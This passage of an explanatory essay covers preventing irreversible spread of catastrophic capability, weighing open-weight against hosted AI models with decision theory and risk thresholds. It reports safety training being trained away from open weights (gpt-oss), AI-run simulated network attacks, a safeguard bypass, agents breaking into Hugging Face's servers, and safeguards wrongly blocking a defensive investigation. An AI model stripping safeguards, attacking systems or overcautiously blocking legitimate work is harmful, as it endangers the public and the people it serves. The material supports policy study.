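# Preventing the irreversible spread of catastrophic capability in dual-use technologies: what a regulator can do, and the limits

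## What irreversible spread of a dangerous capability means

Non-proliferation is the effort to stop the means of mass harm from spreading. Governments began it with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, extended it to chemical and biological weapons, and now argue over whether and how to apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is difficult in all these fields because the technologies are dual-use, meaning that their beneficial and harmful uses rest on the same materials, knowledge or tools. For example, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power reactors can enrich it further for weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science written with guidance from government-nominated experts, that AI features useful in medicine or research can also serve harmful ends.

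A catastrophic capability is the practical ability to cause mass death or damage on a comparable scale. A state with enough weapon-grade uranium, a working bomb design and trained staff has this capability, but a student who only understands how a nuclear weapon works does not.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. It is irreversible when no authority can undo it, because no authority can find and withdraw every copy of the information or remove know-how from the people who have learned it. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan left a Dutch contractor with centrifuge designs and used them to build an enrichment plant in Pakistan. His network later sold designs and parts to Libya, among others. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and American aircraft soon carried centrifuge parts out of the country, which reversed part of the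 spread. Nobody could recover the network's electronic drawings in the same way, because anyone who held them could copy them without leaving a trace.

### Irreparable harm and irreversible spread

Discussions of irreversibility often confuse harm that nobody can repair with spread that nobody can undo. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The harm was irreparable, but the accident gave nobody a new means of killing, and the authorities could close the plant.

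Spread can also be permanent and do little damage. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output, meaning offensive text. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. Microsoft could not get the copies back, but 404 Media described no injury from them.

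The irreversible spread of a catastrophic capability is serious because the risk accumulates for as long as the capability exists. Suppose that all the holders together have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent after ten years and about 40 per cent after fifty. If an authority could withdraw the capability after two years, the total would stop at about 2 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is arbitrary, and the rate may not stay constant, since vaccines or more secure software may lower it and cheaper equipment may raise it. Repeated releases add to the problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

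### Why ordinary regulation depends on correction

Most product regulation allows products onto the market and corrects mistakes later. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes writes to the registered owners and replaces the part. The recall works because each car is a separate object, the maker knows roughly where the cars are, and the owners want the repair. Someone who has downloaded a dangerous file to misuse it has no reason to cooperate with a recall.

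Fines and damages work only if a court can identify an offender who has something to lose, and if money can at least partly make up for the loss. When a file has been published, the person who uses it to cause harm may be a stranger to the person who published it. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible for an AI model that someone else has modified for harmful purposes. Even where the law names a responsible party, no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

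Revising standards after accidents works only if society can survive the accidents and learn from them. Aviation rules improved after successive crashes, while airlines modified or retired older aircraft. Copied information can't be withdrawn in this way, so a stricter rule for releasing AI models would apply to new models but would not remove the copies of earlier ones that people had already downloaded.

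A regulator can therefore correct its mistakes by trial and error only when it errs toward refusal. If it wrongly refuses a release, it can usually permit it later, but it cannot undo a release it wrongly permitted. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of keeping such a choice open while information that could change it is still arriving. Refusal can also do harm that later permission does not undo, as when a patient dies while a useful technology is restricted.

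### Open-weight and hosted models

In AI, whether later correction is possible depends largely on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the files, some freely available software and enough processors can run the model.

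Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, and the weights stay there. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important boundary at public download, after which the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down.

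The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reaches the same conclusion by looking at misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, banning users, and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) as measures that require control over access. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training. Developers can also publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it.

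A developer that controls access to its model can detect misuse and respond to it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how, in 2026, the AI company Anthropic found people using its hosted model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer would have had no accounts to inspect.

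The other event was a withdrawal. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the order. The company understood the concern to be a narrow method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and said that other public models could do what the method had revealed. If Anthropic was right, the order was a mistake that interrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the government corrected it in under three weeks. The order could take effect only because the weights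 had never left the company's control.

A developer can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot take back the answers and code that users have already obtained. A rival may also have trained another model on the hosted model's outputs to reproduce its abilities, a process called distillation. Somebody may also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the equivalent of an open-weight model, possibly one more capable than any that developers had chosen to publish.

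The permanence of open weights also has benefits. According to AISI, these include a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue, and the ability to run the model privately without sending data to anyone. A hospital that had built its software on downloaded weights could have kept using them under an order like that of 12 June. Control by a provider can also obstruct defenders. When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked part of it, CBS News reports, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

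Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights openly. Some providers let customers adapt a model while the weights stay on the provider's servers, and some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. The licence may give the developer grounds to sue a user it can identify, but it does not remove copies already downloaded. An open-weight model may also be available through a commercial service, which makes it look like a hosted one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which favours open release, notes that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers. Closing one service therefore does not stop the others or any private copies.

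### Six cases compared

The same questions apply outside AI. The table sets the two kinds of model beside four older cases.

| Case | Cost of copying | Visibility of possession | Ability to withdraw | What else a holder needs before the thing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | High: every further kilogram takes an enrichment plant, feed material and time | Fairly high: inspectors can measure declared stocks, though a small diverted amount is easier to hide | Good, if an authority can locate it and gain access: it can seize, remove or dilute the material | A sufficient quantity at high enrichment, a weapon design, and people able to build it |
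| Published pathogen sequence | Almost nothing | Almost none: it is a short text file | None once readers hold copies | A laboratory, biological materials and considerable skill |
| Encryption source code | Almost nothing | Low, and possession says little, since everyday products contain such code | None | A separate harmful plan, which the code helps to conceal |
| Printable gun file | Almost nothing | Almost none for the file; a finished gun is a physical object | None for the file; police can seize guns | A printer, suitable materials, ammunition and some skill |
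| Open model weights | Low: a large download | Low for a private copy; running a large model at scale takes noticeable hardware | Very little: hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users | Computing power, and whatever the particular harm requires |
| Hosted model | High for outsiders, who would have to steal or imitate it | High to the provider, which has accounts and logs | Good: the provider can cut off one user or all | An account, a way round the safeguards, and whatever the particular harm requires |

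In four of the six rows, copying is easy and withdrawal fails. Those four are not equally dangerous, mostly because of the differences shown in the last column. A printed gun threatens a few people at a time, so the permanent spread of its design file is unwelcome but does not spread a catastrophic capability. Encryption code protects payments and private messages for nearly everyone who has it. A pathogen sequence is closer to enabling mass harm, but anyone who has it still needs physical material, and companies that synthesise DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Such a check is a control point, meaning a step where a regulator can observe or refuse an attempt to gain a capability. A later control point may still work after the information has spread permanently.

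For open weights, the last column depends on the type of harm. A model might advise a would-be biological attacker, who would still have to do the laboratory work. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself. AISI tested this on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost roughly $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the attack and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell further short, although the network had no active defenders. Even so, the cost of computing is unlikely to be much of a barrier once an open-weight model has the necessary skill.

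Uranium is the easiest of the six to control, and that is partly luck. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that the atomic bomb project would have come to nothing if a few physical quantities had differed by a factor of two. Kembery argues that the bomb might equally have been easy to build, and that preventing its use by acceptable means would then have been far harder. Regulators have a similar point of control in AI, the large computing clusters that train leading models, which are expensive and difficult to hide. Kembery argues that smaller models and decentralised training may weaken this control, so that regulators would see less of the technology even before anyone published a model's weights.

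A regulator therefore has to decide first how much evidence of danger justifies a restriction, then test whether the technology meets that standard and estimate how soon others will have the capability anyway. It can then choose what to control, such as materials and equipment, publication, or the release of model weights, and make sure someone uses the time gained to build defences. It needs legal powers for all of this, with limits on them. It also needs agreement with other governments, because a file published in one country is soon available in the rest.

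## Deciding how much evidence to require before restricting

A regulator rarely knows at the outset whether a new capability is dangerous. If it demands strong evidence before restricting anything, it will sometimes permit a release that it cannot undo, and if it acts on weak evidence, it will sometimes keep a harmless technology from people who would benefit. The usual way to balance these errors is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the 1970s economists showed that this method, as analysts then commonly applied it, led to too many irreversible decisions.

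### The value of waiting

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of wild land that its owner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the land will prove if it stays wild. An owner who waits a year can use what is learned in the meantime to decide whether to develop, but an owner who develops now loses that chance. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will approve irreversible projects more often than they should, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

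Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the mathematics. A planner who must decide today picks the option with the higher average result. A planner who can wait picks the better option in each possible future, and the average of those results is never lower. In symbols, E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the uncertain results of the two options and E means the average over possible futures. The difference between the two sides is the quasi-option value. It exists only if new information arrives while the choice is still open.

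The same reasoning applies to a technology that nobody can withdraw after release. Suppose that, in some common unit of benefit and harm, release yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the capability proves dangerous and causes a single loss of 150 in the second period. Releasing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 and never releasing is worth 0, so release is the better of these two options. But suppose the regulator can also wait one period while tests show whether the capability is dangerous, and then permit release only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though it gives up the whole first-period benefit.

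Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the value of the best choice available without waiting from the value of waiting, which gives 9 − 5 = 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare waiting for information with waiting without it. A regulator that had learned nothing by the second period would refuse a release worth 10 − 15 = −5, so waiting without information is worth 0 and the quasi-option value is 9. They treat this value as a notional tax on the irreversible choice. The tax reduces the value of the release to 5 − 9 = −4, so an analyst who ignores the possibility of learning still makes the right decision, which is to wait.

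In the same example, if *p* is the probability of danger, releasing now is worth 20 − 150*p* and waiting for the test is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is better than releasing now when *p* is above about 7 per cent, whereas a permanent ban is better only when *p* is above about 13 per cent. The regulator can therefore justify a short restriction on weaker evidence than a ban, provided that it learns something in the meantime. The restriction also depends on a reliable test. At a 10 per cent probability of danger, releasing now is better than waiting if the test passes more than about 29 per cent of dangerous capabilities as safe.

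Immediate release can be the better choice even when it is irreversible. If the benefit in the example were 15 a period instead of 10, immediate release would be worth 15 and waiting 13.5. Arrow and Fisher said that an irreversible action could still be the right one, and Fisher and Hanemann repeated this in reply to critics who had read the theory as a general argument for preservation.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. In a survey of only 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75 per cent of what people would pay on average for the improvements. Neither study looked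 at anything close to the release of a dangerous technology, so a regulator would have to work out the value case by case.

Economists have also debated how far the theory extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Publishing a file is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the simple version of the theory fits it fairly well.

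### When only use reveals the danger

Now suppose that no test can reveal the danger and that people discover it only when the technology is in wide use. After waiting one period, the regulator knows no more than before. A release would then be worth −5, so the regulator would refuse it, and waiting is worth 0. Immediate release is worth 5, so it is better. As the OECD notes, delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

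Fisher and Hanemann called this dependent learning, because the information depends on the development. They gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company finds out how much there is by drilling exploratory wells. They thought such cases were less common than critics supposed, because the uncertainty usually concerns environmental harm, which scientists can study without developing anything. They also asked how much development is necessary to get the information.

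That second question matters a great deal in the example. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the users would reveal the truth, and both benefit and harm shrink in proportion. The regulator in effect releases a tenth of the technology now, which is worth 0.5, and holds back the rest until it knows the answer, which is worth 8.1. The total of 8.6 is nearly as good as a perfect test. The calculation fails if the technology is a file, because one participant in the trial can copy it to everyone else, and the harm is then no longer a tenth of the total.

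A hosted model avoids this difficulty if the provider can withdraw it completely before the loss occurs. The regulator can then permit full use in the first period and let it continue only if the model proves safe, which is worth 10 + 9 = 19, far more than any other option. The figure is generous because it assumes that ordinary use reveals the danger before anyone exploits it, that hosting is as useful as open weights, and that nobody steals the model or trains a copy on its answers. But even if hosting were worth only half as much to users, the result would be 9.5, slightly better than waiting for a perfect test.

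Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology whose effects become known through both use and the passage of time. In each period a firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator. It may also gain more than society from success, or suffer less from failure, so it tends to move too fast. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale in each period and changes as information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale where it would stop if it ran the technology itself, and lets the firm go more slowly.

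Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however its interests diverge from society's within the model. The basic reason is that a firm inclined to move too fast will hold back only when it has good reason to, for example because it may soon receive bad news. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it halfway through.

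A speed limit on deployment suits hosted models, because a provider can add users or permitted uses in steps. It does little once a developer has published a model's weights. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) places the irreversible step even earlier, in research and development, arguing that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

Limited trials also require some idea of what to look for. Regulatory sandboxes are supervised trials of limited length and scale. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, thinks they suit general-purpose AI models badly, because a model has so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the loss from wrongly permitting or forbidding it.

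### When a rival may release the same thing

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator dealing with a single developer, but a real regulator may hold back one company while another, perhaps abroad, releases an equivalent. In the example with a perfect test, let *q* be the probability that a rival releases the same capability at the start of the second period. If that happens, the public receives the second-period benefit and bears the full risk, for a net value of 10 − 15 = −5. Waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 9 − 14*q*, which is better than immediate release only while *q* is below about 0.29.

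| Chance that a rival releases | Value of waiting, if danger is 10 per cent likely | Probability of danger above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 5.5 | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 14 per cent |
| 75 per cent | −1.5 | 29 per cent |
| 100 per cent | −5 | Never |

In the last row, waiting is never better, however dangerous the capability, because the rival is certain to release. The harm will happen anyway, and delay only loses the first-period benefit. This assumes that people do nothing useful with the delay. If defenders instead learn from the tests what to repair, and their work halves the loss from a rival's release, waiting is worth 9 − 6.5*q* and remains the better choice until *q* reaches about 0.62. A regulator that asks only whether a rival will release may therefore give up on waiting too early. The estimate of *q* has to cover theft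 and independent development as well as a competitor's product.

This calculation includes only the public's benefits and losses. A company considering its own release would also count the market share it might lose to the rival, and so would give more weight to the losses from waiting than a regulator should.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a less exact form of this reasoning that governments have written into international documents. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has criticised the principle for two decades, and his *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* quotes two influential versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, which bars governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature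 is much stronger, suggesting that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

The weak version is consistent with the arithmetic above. It permits action when danger is only 10 per cent likely, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough, because "cost-effective" still requires a comparison of costs and benefits. The strong version replaces that comparison with a demand for proof of safety. If the danger in the example were only 1 per cent likely, immediate release would be worth 18.5 and waiting 9.9, but the strong version would still require the regulator to wait.

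Sunstein's main objection to a rule against acting under uncertainty is that it would forbid regulation as well as the technology, because regulation also creates risks that nobody fully understands. Regulation can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered and delay allows irreversible warming. In the worked example, the regulator should delay release if the permanent loss from delay is at most 4, and allow immediate release if it is higher.

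In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein proposes two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. The first holds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option. Keeping that ability can cost more than it is worth, so regulators still have to compare its cost with its value. The second holds that where catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses and partly because the probabilities may be unknown.

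Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, makes a distinction similar to the earlier one between irreversible spread and irreparable harm. "Irreversibility" can refer to the value of keeping choices open or to the loss of something unique and irreplaceable. Quasi-option value covers only the first meaning. In the example, the figure of 150 includes a judgment of how bad the lost lives would be.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that precaution is sometimes justified. But they argue that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on harm that has occurred. The justification should be stronger still if the restriction falls on companies that are not responsible for the misuse, or if less restrictive alternatives exist. Their preferred alternative is resilience, the capacity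 to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source.

The example can include the objection about alternatives. If better defences cut the possible loss from 150 to below 110, immediate release is the better choice at a 10 per cent probability of danger. But somebody has to build the defences in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have a poor record of doing so. Their preference for demonstrated harm is harder to apply to open weights, because once the harm has occurred, a restriction can affect only the next model.

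### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general difficulty behind these disputes. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, the economy depends on the technology so heavily that control is expensive and slow. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refiners and carmakers had built their products around long before the evidence on health was strong enough to persuade governments to remove it.

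Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, advised decision-makers to choose technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct easily, and to keep alternatives available while they learn. For an AI regulator, this is an argument for offering a new capability through a hosted service before anyone publishes it. It also suggests that the regulator should ask how a release could be corrected as well as how likely it is to do harm.

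The dilemma does not apply to every technology, because late control can work when a harmful technology needs a continuing supply of something. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosols for decades before governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. The agreement succeeded because a small number of factories made the chemicals and the damage slowed when production fell. Countries could eventually phase out leaded petrol because drivers regularly need more petrol. Someone with a downloaded model needs no further supply from the developer, so late control is close to impossible.

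The harms can sometimes be foreseen from the start. Physicists understood by 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible, several years before anyone built one, and biologists know in broad terms what a more transmissible virus could do. The uncertainty is often about whether a particular model or experiment gives people the capability, and a regulator can investigate that before release.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

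In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if some future invention made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, and humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. As the previous section noted, this turned out to be impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

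Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, society has limited ability to prevent individuals from acting or to solve global problems collectively, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy others even if doing so greatly harmed them. He considers restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, greatly strengthening preventive policing and strengthening global governance. His most controversial example is a system in which everyone wears a device that monitors what they do.

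The vulnerable world hypothesis implies that a regulator should prepare before there is evidence against any particular technology. If it waits until a technology appears that would by default destroy civilisation, it may not have time to acquire the means to control it. The absence of a catastrophe so far gives limited reassurance, because if one had ended civilisation, nobody would be around to record it.

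A common criticism is that the urn leaves out connections between inventions. Vaccines, sensors and automated software repair change how dangerous a later discovery is, so the same ball might be black in one decade and harmless in another. Bostrom partly accepts this and recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A second criticism of the remedy is that a government able to watch everyone could itself cause a lasting catastrophe, and its subjects might have no way to remove it from power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and presents the hypothesis as a reason to weigh such powers, without endorsing them outright.

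Kapoor and Narayanan do not mention Bostrom, but one of their arguments about AI policy applies to him. They expect other dual-use digital technologies to follow AI. If each one justifies new controls, temporary measures against a specific danger turn into a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build and publish. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. Bostrom's hypothesis does not answer this, because it does not identify which inventions are black balls or how common they are. It gives a regulator a good reason to acquire testing staff and carefully limited emergency powers, which are useful in many possible futures, but only a weak reason to ban a particular technology.

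### Very large losses and guessed probabilities

The calculations above used a loss of 150. With a perfect test and no rival, waiting is better than immediate release when the probability of danger exceeds 10 ÷ (*L* − 10), where *L* is the loss. That threshold is about 7 per cent for a loss of 150, about 0.7 per cent for 1,500, and less than one in 100,000 for 1.5 million. The evidence needed to justify a delay therefore shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the feared loss. Under this rule, anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can justify a restriction, even if its probability is too small for any test to confirm or refute.

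If the regulator treats the loss as infinite, expected value cannot rank immediate release against waiting, even if one is a thousand times more likely to end in disaster. Any chance of disaster above zero gives immediate release an expected value of minus infinity. Waiting has the same expected value, because it also carries some chance of disaster: a rival may release the same capability, or the test may be wrong.

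Real losses are limited because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than exist, but the limit is vastly higher if the regulator also counts everyone who might otherwise have lived in the future. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a proposal for reforming how American agencies assess such risks, Phillips-Robins (2022) notes that some researchers consider extinction far worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. He analyses the two together because they raise largely the same policy questions. The estimated losses differ enormously, however, and the decision whether to count future people can affect the result more than any evidence about the technology.

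The average loss is also hard to estimate when losses follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than *x* is 1/*x*ᵃ, for losses of at least 1. The average loss is then *a* ÷ (*a* − 1), which is 3 when *a* is 1.5, 11 when *a* is 1.1 and 101 when *a* is 1.01. When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. A regulator with a short record of mostly small accidents could not tell these cases apart with any confidence, because the average depends on extreme losses that have not yet happened.

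Phillips-Robins prefers quantified analysis to the precautionary principle because, following Milton Friedman, he argues that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Someone who takes the subway has in effect judged a terrorist attack unlikely, and a regulator that permits a release has treated the danger as small enough, whatever it says about uncertainty. He therefore disagrees with scholars who conclude that regulators should stop using probabilities for catastrophes. He cites the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who believe that such numbers mislead and that people can talk about these events only through stories. But where the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, he warns agencies not to rely on the numbers alone and asks them to give a full justification in words as well.

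Friedman's argument shows that every decision implies a probability, but not that the probability is accurate. A regulator's guess is still a guess once it is written down. Agencies can also err in the opposite direction by rounding small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, which the US Supreme Court has allowed in some circumstances, according to Phillips-Robins.

Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the basic example this favours waiting, whose worst outcome is 0, over immediate release, whose worst outcome is 20 − 150 = −130. But if there is any chance that a rival will release, however small, the worst outcome of waiting becomes 10 − 150 = −140, and the rule recommends immediate release. A remote possibility can therefore reverse the decision, which is the same fault that makes expected value unreliable when losses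 are enormous.

A regulator can limit the damage from guesswork by calculating the break-even probability and then asking whether the evidence puts the danger above or below it. This is often easier than estimating the probability exactly. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, distinguishes risks with a known probability from those for which regulators know only a range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1 and 10 per cent. In the worked example, that range includes the 7 per cent threshold, so it does not settle whether to permit the release. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 1 and 5 per cent, the regulator should permit the release, and if it raised the lower end above 7 per cent, the regulator should wait. A range of 10 to 20 per cent would already justify the delay, and further study of the probability would not change the decision.

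## Testing whether a technology crosses the danger threshold

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a regulator had a test to separate dangerous capabilities from safe ones. To design one, the regulator must replace the word "catastrophic" with a question that an experiment can answer. The question must specify a harmful scenario, the actor who causes the harm, the help that the technology gives the actor, and a baseline of what the actor could do without that help. For example, a regulator might ask how much more likely a person with no laboratory training is to produce a known pathogen with an AI model than with a search engine alone.

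Whether a technology crosses the danger threshold can depend on who is using it. A model that helps a beginner may add nothing to what a virologist already knows, and a tool that speeds up an expert's work may be useless to a beginner who cannot tell when its answers are wrong. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers' thresholds for often not stating whether the user is a novice or an expert. Zhang proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before they begin. Medical researchers register trial designs in advance for a similar reason, to avoid choosing a convenient comparison after seeing the results.

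Ordinary users do not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the altered version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. A regulator therefore needs to find out what the most skilled likely attacker could turn the model into, and then who could use the result.

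Some older industries set numerical limits on the risk of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, and that the UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Engineers can estimate such rates from long records of component failures. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds cover only part of the risk because they leave out how many people would attempt an attack and how well others could stop it.

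### Marginal risk and its baseline

Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to what people could already do without it. The idea comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024), which sets out six steps for assessing open-weight models. In the first three, the analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. In the last three, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

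In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models clearly added to the harm from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt the models to depict a particular person and non-experts could then use the adapted versions. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to automate searches for software flaws. That was before open-weight models could carry out part of a simulated network attack by themselves, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's test.

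The test result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 attempts at some attack succeed when the attackers have only a search engine, and that the regulator refuses any model that adds more than 5 successes. Five open-weight models then appear one after another, each adding 4 successes to the previous total. If the regulator compares each model with the best one already available, it approves all five, and the number of successes triples to 30. If it compares each with the search engine, it approves the first but refuses the second, which would bring the total to 18.

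*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the gradual rise in the first case a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* classes the search engine as a pre-AI baseline and the best available model as a post-AI baseline, and says developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which applies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should never justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one.

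The post-AI baseline gives the true effect of a single decision. Once the first model in the example is public, refusing the second prevents only 4 successes in every 1,000 attempts and deprives everyone of whatever the second model does better. But if the regulator also cares about the total increase in successes, it needs a limit on that increase, measured from a fixed date. It can then use the post-AI comparison to decide whether a particular refusal prevents enough harm to justify losing the model's benefits.

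GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes company policies that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator can avoid this among the companies it supervises by applying the same limit to all of them, but it can't apply that limit to developers abroad.

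The same paper recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. That requires an estimate of the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimating how the models change it. The estimate without AI is easier to make for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, than for biological attacks, which are too rare to give a reliable frequency.

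### Attacking a model before its release

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its language model gpt-oss. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the release version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this inadequate because an attacker can retrain the model, so the OpenAI team retrained it first, before the release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

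"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Afterwards it refused almost no unsafe requests, and its general ability had not declined. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 computer security challenges.

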